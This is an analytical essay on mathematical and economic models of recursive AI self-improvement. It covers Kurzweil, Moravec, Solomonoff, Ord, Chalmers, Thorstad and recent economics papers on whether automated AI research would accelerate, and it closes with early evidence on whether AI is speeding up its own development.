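In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil models computing with two main quantities. V is the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

Substituting one into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. This is the case r = 1, or in his words a "regular Moore's Law". Since his data seemed to show the growth rate rising, he added total spending on computation, N, which he assumed to grow exponentially:

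dW/dt = c₂NV, with N = c₃e^(c₄t).

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂N, so it rises exponentially because spending does, and the result is double-exponential growth.

The essay has a slip in its last step. Its printed solution simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², and the growth rate of such a curve rises by the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to the 2005 book, solves the equation correctly and does arrive at a double exponential.

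A more serious weakness is that all the acceleration comes from spending, N, which the model takes as given. Kurzweil says that better computers attract more spending, but his equations don't include that effect. If spending stops growing, they give only ordinary exponential growth. The equations describe an industry whose budget keeps growing, and they would be the same if machines never contributed an idea.

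In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) did model machines that contribute to their own improvement. He assumed that each addition to knowledge (W) multiplies computer speed (V), so that V = e^W. When a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If the only change is that computers do the research, knowledge grows in proportion to V, which gives dW/dt = e^W. In Moravec's units the solution is W = −ln(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

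Kurzweil rejected the infinity, arguing in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge that kA log A was more plausible than any power of A above 1. It avoids what he called "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world" and produces the double exponential that he believed was already visible in the long-run data. Ord worked out the same idea before coming across the exchange. In a follow-up, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec tries the form x(1 + log x) and confirms that it gives a "vastly fast double exponential, but without a singularity".

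The 2005 appendix explains where the logarithm might come from. If a network doubles in size, it becomes more useful to each user, but not twice as useful. Kurzweil takes the value of a network of n users to be proportional to log n for each user, and therefore to n log n for the whole network. Ord's version replaces the users with AI researchers, each of whom works a little better with more colleagues to learn from.

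The explanation is reasonable, but neither of Kurzweil's reasons for preferring the double-exponential equation is strong. The price data since 2001 do not show the steadily shortening doubling times that a double exponential requires. A finite world also rules out endless double-exponential growth, just as it rules out infinity, because both curves pass any fixed limit. Growth would have to level off, and neither equation contains a term that makes it do so.

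### Improvement comes in rounds

All the equations so far assume that any gain in capability speeds up research immediately. In practice, an AI system helps design a successor, which developers have to train and test before it can help with anything. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. He compares the process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away. The sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because each increase takes that long to reach the microphone. For AI, the steps may last months or years.

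If Aₙ is capability after n rounds, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ).

Each round of improvement adds a finite amount of capability. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date, so capability is finite at every date, however large the gains are. For example, with f(A) = A², capability reaches infinity in finite time in the continuous model, but it grows only as a double exponential when rounds have a fixed length.

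Ord proves that growth that happens in rounds reaches infinity in finite time if and only if it meets two conditions. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the gain it brings.

- The Zeno condition: the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, or ΣTₙ < ∞.
- The boundlessness condition: the gains add up to more than any fixed number, or ΣΔAₙ = ∞.

Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into a finite time only if their lengths add up to a finite total. This can fail even if generation time approaches zero. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, add up to a total with no limit. But if the first round takes a year and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, infinitely many are over within ten years. The gains in intelligence can even shrink from round to round, as long as they shrink slowly enough that their total has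 no limit.

Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, every round multiplies A by 2^A, and the nth round takes 1/n of a year. In the second, the nth round adds only 1/n to A and takes 1/n^1.01 of a year. Only the second reaches infinity in a finite time, but that is a poor guide to which is more dangerous. Starting from A = 1, the first passes 10⁶⁰⁰ in its fourth round, after two years and one month. The second rises only to about 70 in fifty years and takes about a hundred years to reach infinity.

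A big jump in capability between one AI system and the next is therefore weak evidence about later progress. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving AI, also says that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next.

Generation time differs greatly between the parts of AI development. Ord estimates that an AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to tools and tasks, in seconds. Developing better methods for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system better at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly while everything else stays the same. He thinks it highly unlikely that generation time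 could come arbitrarily close to zero. He also suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories to report generation time.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) argues that physical processes limit how fast machine intelligence can grow. However fast AI systems doing research can think, they must still wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make chips. They can replace some experiments with simulations, but not those on economies or living organisms, which nobody can simulate precisely enough.

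### Solomonoff's example

Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the field from its beginnings in the 1950s, was the first to describe singular growth through self-improving AI. Ord retells his example in a simplified form. Suppose AI systems do all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

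2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After four years, computing speed is infinite.

The original is less tidy and more cautious. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, began with computing costs that halved every four years. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on AI, measured so that R = 1 buys the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. His equations are

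dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac,

where A is set so that a community of constant size 1 would double x every four years. Spending adds machine researchers, and more researchers make computing cheaper faster. For any positive R, however small, c becomes infinite at a finite date. With R = 1 this takes about four and a half years, with R = 0.1 about eleven, and with R = 0.01 about twenty-one. Cutting the budget a hundredfold thus delays the date less than fivefold.

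Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity in his equations. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down, and that the weakest part of his was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He thought "infinity is a bit high", but that growth of at least a hundredfold in the eleven years was very likely. To show what that would mean, he listed a century of discoveries and inventions, from relativity and aeroplanes to fission and the digital computer, and asked readers to imagine them all arriving in a single year.

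Suppose generation time has a floor, so that the doublings in the simplified series shorten as before but none can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 3 years and 10½ months in total. The sixth would take about three weeks without the floor, but with it takes a month, as does every later one. The table counts completed doublings under this floor and some others.

| Shortest possible doubling | Growth by year 4 | By year 5 | By year 6 |
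|---|---|---|---|
| no minimum | infinite | – | – |
| 1 month | 64-fold | 262,144-fold | about a billionfold |
| 3 months | 32-fold | 512-fold | 8,192-fold |
| 6 months | 16-fold | 64-fold | 256-fold |
| 2 years (no speed-up) | 4-fold | 4-fold | 8-fold |

If the doubling time cannot fall below one month, capacity has grown 64-fold by the date on which the model predicted infinity. A sceptic could fairly say that the singularity had failed to arrive. One year later, the gain is about 260,000-fold. Once the doubling time reaches the floor, growth is exponential at a constant rate, which still multiplies capacity by 4,096 every year.

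The height of the floor matters far more than whether the series could in principle reach infinity. Raising the floor from one month to six reduces the year-5 gain from 262,144-fold to 64-fold. Nobody knows where the floor would be for AI research.

If a real intelligence explosion happens, Ord expects it to go roughly as follows. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. Once generation time can fall no further, growth is exponential again but much faster, and eventually levels off.

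### Where growth would level off

The highest limits on machine intelligence are physical. Information cannot travel faster than light, erasing it takes a minimum amount of energy, and a finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of it. In the *Epilogue* (2005) to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil puts the capacity of the universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second and that of an ideal one-kilogram computer at 10⁴². He adds that an intelligence able to create and colonise other universes might exceed any finite level, but he calls the idea speculative.

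These limits are real but too distant to be reassuring. The 2005 book estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, so the ideal one-kilogram computer would be 10²⁶ times more powerful. Getting from the brain's level to that limit would take about 86 doublings, or just over seven years at one doubling a month.

Limits well below those set by physics are more likely to matter, and Ord lists several that could stop an intelligence explosion. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what matter can compute, and the best possible neural network may use that chip poorly. The available data may leave out much of what a system would need to learn, especially knowledge that people never write down. Growth could also stall because later systems inherit a flaw from the AI system that started the process. In that case, two intelligence explosions could end at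 very different levels. Ord therefore objects to the common assumption that the systems an explosion produces will reason perfectly.

Genewein and colleagues identify evaluation as another possible limit. Developers improve a system by scoring what it does, but nobody yet has a way to score general ability that works beyond the human level and can keep pace with rapid improvement. Without one, the process could stall or make systems worse. They also ask whether a model trained on human concepts can form new ones, and doubt that a model trained only on the science known before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. They leave open whether either obstacle would halt progress or only slow it.

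Some researchers have tried to prove that self-improvement must stop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports a result by Zenil that language models trained on their own output cannot improve without bound unless they build symbolic models or keep receiving information from outside. This rules out a sealed system that becomes superintelligent by training only on its own output. The result is much less of an obstacle to the systems companies build, which get outside information from users, software tests, proof checkers and laboratory experiments.

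Growth can feed on itself for a while and still stop, as a simple model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows. Let x be current capability and X the most that the present research approach can achieve. The model compares g, the boost that a gain in capability gives to further research, with σ, the rate at which further gains get harder. It sets

σ = β/(X − x),

where β is a positive constant. Progress amplifies itself while g/σ is above 1. As x approaches X, σ grows without limit and the ratio falls to zero. If g is constant, self-amplification ends when the remaining distance X − x has shrunk to β/g. With X = 10, β = 2 and g = 1, for example, it ends at x = 8. A scientific breakthrough could raise X and start the process again, much as Kurzweil expects a new paradigm to take over from an exhausted one. So the model predicts an end to each burst of growth, but not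 a final ceiling.

Genewein and colleagues call sustained growth towards a singularity "a strong assumption", because limits in finite natural systems usually flatten such growth into an S-curve long before it reaches infinity. They add that nobody knows at what point progress would level off in AI research, which is only beginning to automate itself.

### The same progress on different scales

So far we have treated A as a number that an instrument could measure. Nobody has such an instrument for intelligence, and the shape of a growth curve depends on the scale used.

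Whether machine intelligence appears to grow linearly or exponentially can depend on how it is measured, as chess shows. Chess strength is usually measured in Elo points, which programs have gained at a roughly steady rate for a long time. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, and each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. The programs' ratings have therefore grown linearly while their odds of winning have grown exponentially. Ord sees no fact about chess that makes one of these the true description of their progress.

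Taking a logarithm can also change how other kinds of growth are classified. The logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential, and the logarithm of that is a straight line. Anyone who says that AI progress is "faster than exponential" therefore needs to specify the scale. But if a quantity rises past every limit by some date, its logarithm does too.

However, growth that becomes infinite on one scale can be finite on a scale that has a maximum. Suppose an AI system fails at 10 percent of its tasks, and the failure rate drops by one percentage point a month. At the start it fails once in 10 tasks, after five months once in 20, and after nine months once in 100. After ten months it never fails, and the average number of tasks between failures is infinite. That average has reached a singularity, even though the success rate has only risen steadily from 90 to 100 percent. Ord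 compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the first equations also gave infinite values. Physicists took decades to establish that those infinities came from the choice of coordinates.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. Its "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a system can complete with a given reliability. The time horizon has grown exponentially for years, or perhaps faster. Ord points out that it behaves rather like the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean that a system never fails at the kinds of computer task in METR's collection, however long they are. Such a system might still learn slowly from experience, lack originality, or use far more computing power than another system doing the same work. METR could not measure an infinite horizon, because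 the longest tasks in its collection take a person 16 hours.

At the other extreme, Genewein and colleagues use a theoretical scale that has a maximum by definition. It averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could pose, with more weight on simpler tasks. A mathematical construction called AIXI achieves the highest possible score, but no real computer can run it, so real systems can only approach the maximum. Genewein and colleagues also track "effective compute", which multiplies the gains from better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms. They estimate that it grows about tenfold a year, which would be ten-billion-fold over a decade if the trend held. Even then, AI would fall short of AIXI's score by an unknown amount. They leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute brings exponential or only linear growth in what AI systems can do.

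A regulator therefore cannot confirm a runaway from a curve that shoots upwards, or rule one out from a straight line. More data on the same scale would not settle whether growth is heading for infinity either, because that depends on the whole future course of the curve, and slow growth in one stretch can be offset by faster growth in another. Ord notes that if a measure grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never reach infinity. Many readers would still take those first three months for the start of a singularity, and after two years the measure would have grown by a factor of about three trillion.

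Unbounded machine intelligence is thus very unlikely, and Kurzweil's forecast does not require it. A case for regulation based on that forecast has to rest on how fast capability would grow and how high it would get before levelling off. Even acceleration is not essential to such a case. Ord imagines AI that makes research ten times faster once, with no further speedup. The progress curve keeps its old shape, but each year brings a decade of progress at the human pace, so twenty years' worth of progress happens during the two years it takes to pass a law.

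## Would AI that improves AI keep accelerating or slow down?

In 1965, I. J. Good believed that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Much of the argument since then has been about whether this is certain. Better machines speed up research, but each discovery may also make the next one harder to find. Progress accelerates only if the first effect is stronger than the second.

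### Good's argument and what it leaves out

Good supposes that people will build an ultraintelligent machine, which he defines as one that surpasses them at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine can design better machines than people can, and Good concludes that an intelligence explosion will follow.

If people build the machine, everything up to the explosion follows from the definition. The explosion does not, because it requires the process to repeat, which Ord describes as implicit in Good's argument. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled out the missing step. If people designed the first such machine, it is one of the machines people can design. Since it can improve on any of those, it can improve on itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

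This gives an endless series of better machines, but it leaves open how much better they are. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, the second designs one that is 5 percent better, the third 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, but none is more than about 21 percent better than the first. To rule this out, Chalmers proposed a "proportionality thesis," under which an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

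His full argument has three premises:

1. People will create AI with human-level intelligence.
2. Once it exists, AI more intelligent than any person will soon follow.
3. Once that exists, there will soon be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers adds "absent defeaters" to each premise of his argument. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create better ones, such as a disaster, a lack of interest in building them or deliberate prevention. A law that stopped people from building self-improving AI would be a defeater, so his argument gives no reason to think that regulation would fail. His timescale is also loose. In a 2012 reply to commentators, he argued that superintelligent systems will exist "within centuries" unless there are defeaters.

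### Objections to the premises

In a well-known objection to Kurzweil, Microsoft cofounder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves mainly disputed the first premise. Their article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, appeared in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. They argued that human-level software would require a deep scientific understanding of how people think, which faster chips would not provide. They also argued that science runs into a "complexity brake". The more researchers learn about a natural system as intricate as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, so progress slows.

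Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as its wiring looks, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes. The cortex repeats similar circuits many times and learns the rest. He also denied that software lags behind hardware, citing a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

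Allen and Greaves were wrong that building advanced AI would require first working out how people think. Companies built today's systems by training large networks on text, so the brake on brain science did little to slow that work. Kurzweil's genome calculation didn't contribute either, since nobody built those systems by decoding the brain's design. But a complexity brake could still operate in AI research itself. That would be an objection to the third premise, because each improvement might take more work than the last, even when AI systems do the designing.

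In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may become as intelligent as humans. He doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours.

Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by suggesting that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it is weak evidence about returns after many rounds of improvement. It is also not obvious that the difference was small, and some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design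 a computer. The objection succeeds because the thesis says "always", which is far more than one example can support. Without the thesis, the third premise is only plausible.

Thorstad also thinks claims of such extraordinary growth need extraordinary evidence. In one model from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence takes seven and a half months to double for the first time. It reaches a thousand times its starting level just before the end of the eighteenth month, when it becomes infinite. World population once seemed to follow this kind of curve, and in a famous model from 1960 it reached infinity by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

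That is a good reason to distrust the end of such a curve, but a weaker one to distrust its beginning. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects capability to reach infinity. They claim that the curve could fit a substantial part of the rise, which might cover many orders of magnitude before something stops it. Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author defend a more modest hypothesis in a reply to Thorstad and other sceptics. According to *Rebooting the singularity*, a post introducing their paper, a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one and much easier to defend.

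### The condition for acceleration

Bostrom describes the speed of improvement as a ratio. On top is the effort that goes into improving AI, weighted by its quality, and underneath is the effort that each further unit of improvement takes. Thorstad finds Bostrom's reasons for expecting a high ratio too weak, but the ratio itself is useful, because economists have a version with parts they can try to measure. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain ordinary economic growth:

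dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

For AI, A is software efficiency, meaning how much a system can do with a given amount of computing. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ = 0.6, they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about a quarter for the same number of researchers.

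With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore slows down whenever β is above zero. AI changes this by supplying the researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Growth is faster than exponential when the exponent on A is greater than 1, which happens exactly when λ is greater than β. The table gives an example of each case. Every column starts at 1 and would double in a year if its initial growth rate stayed constant.

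| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = β | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 2.1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| After 3 years | 15 | 8 | 5.7 |
| After 5 years | 370 | 32 | 14 |
| After 6 years | 7,400 | 64 | 21 |
| Each doubling takes | 13% less time than the last | the same time | 15% more time than the last |

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the equation reaches infinity after 7.2 years, though it would stop describing reality before then. With the values swapped, progress never stops, but the tenth doubling takes 3.7 years, compared with about three months in the first case. The two curves are only 10 percent apart after one year, so it would be hard to tell from early growth which one AI was following.

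Because A stands for efficiency, the equation describes a growing number of AI researchers who never get smarter. Ord calls this a labour explosion. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work to make their successors more intelligent.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the condition more generally, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1 percent change in another. They calculate the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. In the main loop, better algorithms raise AI capability, and higher capability speeds up the search for better algorithms. To the strength of this loop they add the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones. If the total is greater than 1, progress keeps accelerating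 even when people, chips and other outside inputs stop growing. In the simpler model, the direct effect is 1 − β and the strength of the loop through AI researchers is λ, so the total exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β.

The general version also answers another of Thorstad's objections. He points out that exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. He adds that it would be odd to call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent than those of 1972 because their chips have 33 million times as many transistors. That is true, but the strength of the loop depends on how much improvements in algorithms speed up the search for further improvements, whatever scale is used for intelligence. On a scale where capability rises slowly, each point of capability adds more to research.

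### How fast ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that remain are the hardest to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. For computing, he cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in 2020 that research productivity in semiconductors had fallen eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the usual pace because the industry put about eighteen times as much research effort into them. Thorstad thinks replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this, because AI would be left with the same hard problems.

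These figures are strong evidence that β is above zero, but not that it is greater than λ, and the semiconductor figures suggest that it is smaller. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times. That is about five doublings of capacity for each doubling of effort, a ratio that equals λ/β in the model when growth is steady. If the number of chip designers had risen in proportion to chip capacity, as it might if computers did the designing, progress would have accelerated despite the eighteen-fold decline. This calculation is somewhat generous because it credits the chip industry with advances that it took from other fields. It also leaves out the factories needed to make the chips.

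For AI software, the ratio is closer to the threshold of one. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. They concluded that feedback from AI systems doing research could plausibly overcome diminishing returns, even without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same report as evidence that software progress does not sustain itself without this feedback. The two conclusions are compatible because ideas can get harder to find while AI adds researchers fast enough to compensate.

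The estimates are imprecise. A draft of the reply to Thorstad gave the ratio for linear programming, a kind of optimisation software, as 1.51. In the comments on *Rebooting the singularity*, a reader who had checked the original study reported a middle estimate of 1.077, and the author replied that the figures were meant to come from a simpler calculation in the same study. The reader also caught a misprint in the 90 percent range. The correct range, 0.82 to 2.42, includes both acceleration and slowdown. For AI as a whole, Cunningham and colleagues use a ratio of exactly one, on the rough assumption that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would put the ratio at about two.

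### Do copies add up like researchers?

Past data may be a poor guide to λ, because laboratories have never been able to multiply their researchers a thousandfold. The standard model assumes that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor however many there already are. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He imagines a team trying to raise the productivity of a robot factory. Productivity will not double in the next ten minutes however many of today's engineers join the team, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

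AI research has similar delays. In a training run, some calculations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A laboratory can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, storing every version would need a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they found.

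Trammell therefore adds a separate quantity to the model, the technology for dividing up research and combining the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

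We can't distinguish these possibilities using historical growth rates, because in the past a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit. But if those rates show that software efficiency has grown more slowly than research effort, Trammell's model also rules out an explosion on fixed inputs. He still expects that automating research will probably produce an explosion. To measure the missing quantity, he suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and recording when extra agents stop helping.

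Readers of *Rebooting the singularity* argued over whether identical copies count as separate researchers. One commenter objected that different people bring different ideas and training to a problem, while copies of an AI system do not. The author asked readers to imagine a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher at a top laboratory. Her copies would start with the same ideas but could learn new ones, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring has to accept less talented people. The commenter agreed about the first few copies, but thought a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots. Trammell sees the same weakness in today's AI systems. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to make AI teams more varied in time.

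### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. With a fixed supply of chips, they might compensate by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. If they can't, adding more researchers soon becomes pointless.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, researchers can substitute for computing fairly easily. When it is below 1, neither is much use without the other. For example, suppose σ = 0.5, the two inputs have equal weight, and a laboratory starts with one unit of each. Even infinitely many researchers would then only double its effective research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how the condition for an explosion changes:

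- If σ > 1, the condition is λ > β, as before.
- If σ = 1, it is (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of computing in research.
- If σ < 1, β has to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

In the middle case, progress in the earlier example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, no longer accelerates if computing has a weight of more than a third. When σ is below 1, an explosion is very unlikely, because it would require ideas to keep getting easier to find, and a field like that could explode even with a fixed number of human researchers.

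Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies' use of computing and researchers changed with prices. Their data has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From this, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that researchers can readily substitute for computing.

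The second specification assumes that research needs experiments close in size to the leading models. As those models grew, experiments became more expensive even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that researchers could not do without the experiments. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

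So the same 27 observations support an explosion under one assumption and nearly rule it out under the other. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs took 10 percent. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but if it changed, it could distort both results, especially the second. Whitfill and Wu rightly treat their findings as inconclusive. I would put little weight on either number until a laboratory runs an experiment that randomly assigns its teams different amounts of staff and computing.

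A shortage of chips could also hold back the training of the finished systems. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. One study they cite found that pretraining efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case they describe, better algorithms stop raising capability once they require more computing power for training than is available, so a thousand AI researchers could produce excellent algorithms that nobody had enough chips to use.

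### Feedback through chips and the economy

The supply of chips would not stay fixed for long if AI were making money. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

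Several weak feedback loops can make growth accelerate together even if none could alone. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8 percent and chip research by 0.3 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.8 percent and software research by 0.3 percent. If only software improved, its growth would slow down, because 0.8 is less than 1. But if both improve by 1 percent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, and growth accelerates. For larger networks, Davidson and colleagues put all the effects in a matrix and check whether its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, is above 1.

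A simple simulation based on recent trends in AI starts with software research fully automated and other sectors 5 percent automated. Its equations reach a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if tasks are automated quickly enough. The simulation is good evidence that software research need not be self-sustaining on its own. It is weaker evidence about dates, because it starts from full automation of software research, and nobody knows when that will happen.

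A single company can also have an economic loop. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better AI brings in revenue, which the company spends on more chips and data, and that this is already happening without visibly affecting national output. They expect the wider economic loops to be slower than the software one because companies have to build factories, power supplies and data centres. Local opposition can also interrupt these loops. In the first three months of 2026, it led developers to cancel at least twenty data-centre projects in the United States.

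Today a country that doubles its machines without doubling its workforce gets less than twice the output. If AI could replace workers throughout the economy, the country could invest in more workers as well as more machines. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that growth then tends to explode in standard models, because technology improves on top of the extra inputs. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it.

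The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of such a change in American economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he reasoned that information technology can come to dominate growth only if it substitutes easily for other inputs. If it does, capital's share of income should rise and productivity growth should accelerate. Most of his tests were negative, and the trends that did point towards a singularity were so slow that he put any singularity about a century or more away. His data predate current AI systems, but a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that nine in ten had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

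### Acceleration that stays narrow

Those executives could be right even if AI research were accelerating, because the main feedback loop depends only on the abilities that help AI systems find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from the broad capabilities that raise output elsewhere in the economy.

AI systems improve fastest where a computer can easily check the answer. A program either passes its tests or fails, a training run has a measurable cost, and proof-checking software can verify a mathematical argument. Good management or sound clinical judgement is much harder to score. Progress could therefore accelerate in programming, mathematics and games while remaining slow in work that is hard to score. Whether the acceleration spreads to other work depends on how much each gain in algorithms adds to broad capabilities. If that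 contribution shrinks quickly enough, for instance because the right data are missing, broad progress can slow while narrow progress accelerates.

The same thing can happen within AI research. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the computing, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process a hundred times as efficient cuts the total computing needed by 49.5 percent, so overall efficiency almost doubles. Another hundredfold improvement adds only about 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. It ends when the part that AI cannot improve uses most of the computing, or when the part it can improve nears its limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient.

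Growth spurts seem to me the most likely form of acceleration in the near term. AI is better at some parts of research than others, so I would be surprised if every part sped up together. A spurt could stall at a part AI couldn't do, then resume if AI learned to do it. In other fields, from cancer treatment to software design, Jones (2025) finds that AI's effect depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are.

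But a narrow acceleration might broaden. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that is good only at raising benchmark scores. While looking for higher scores, it might discover an algorithm that lets models learn from very few examples and keep learning after release. Such models could learn to do work that nobody had known how to score.

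## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI systems now write most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at OpenAI they carry out research tasks that would take a person several hours. By November 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can watch the same researchers do the same work both with and without AI.

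### Trials and surveys

Randomised trials come closest to that comparison. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They took about 20 percent longer with AI, but believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The slowdown finding is now out of date, since the developers used early-2025 models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had limited practice with them. Their misjudgement still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people estimating how much AI helps them.

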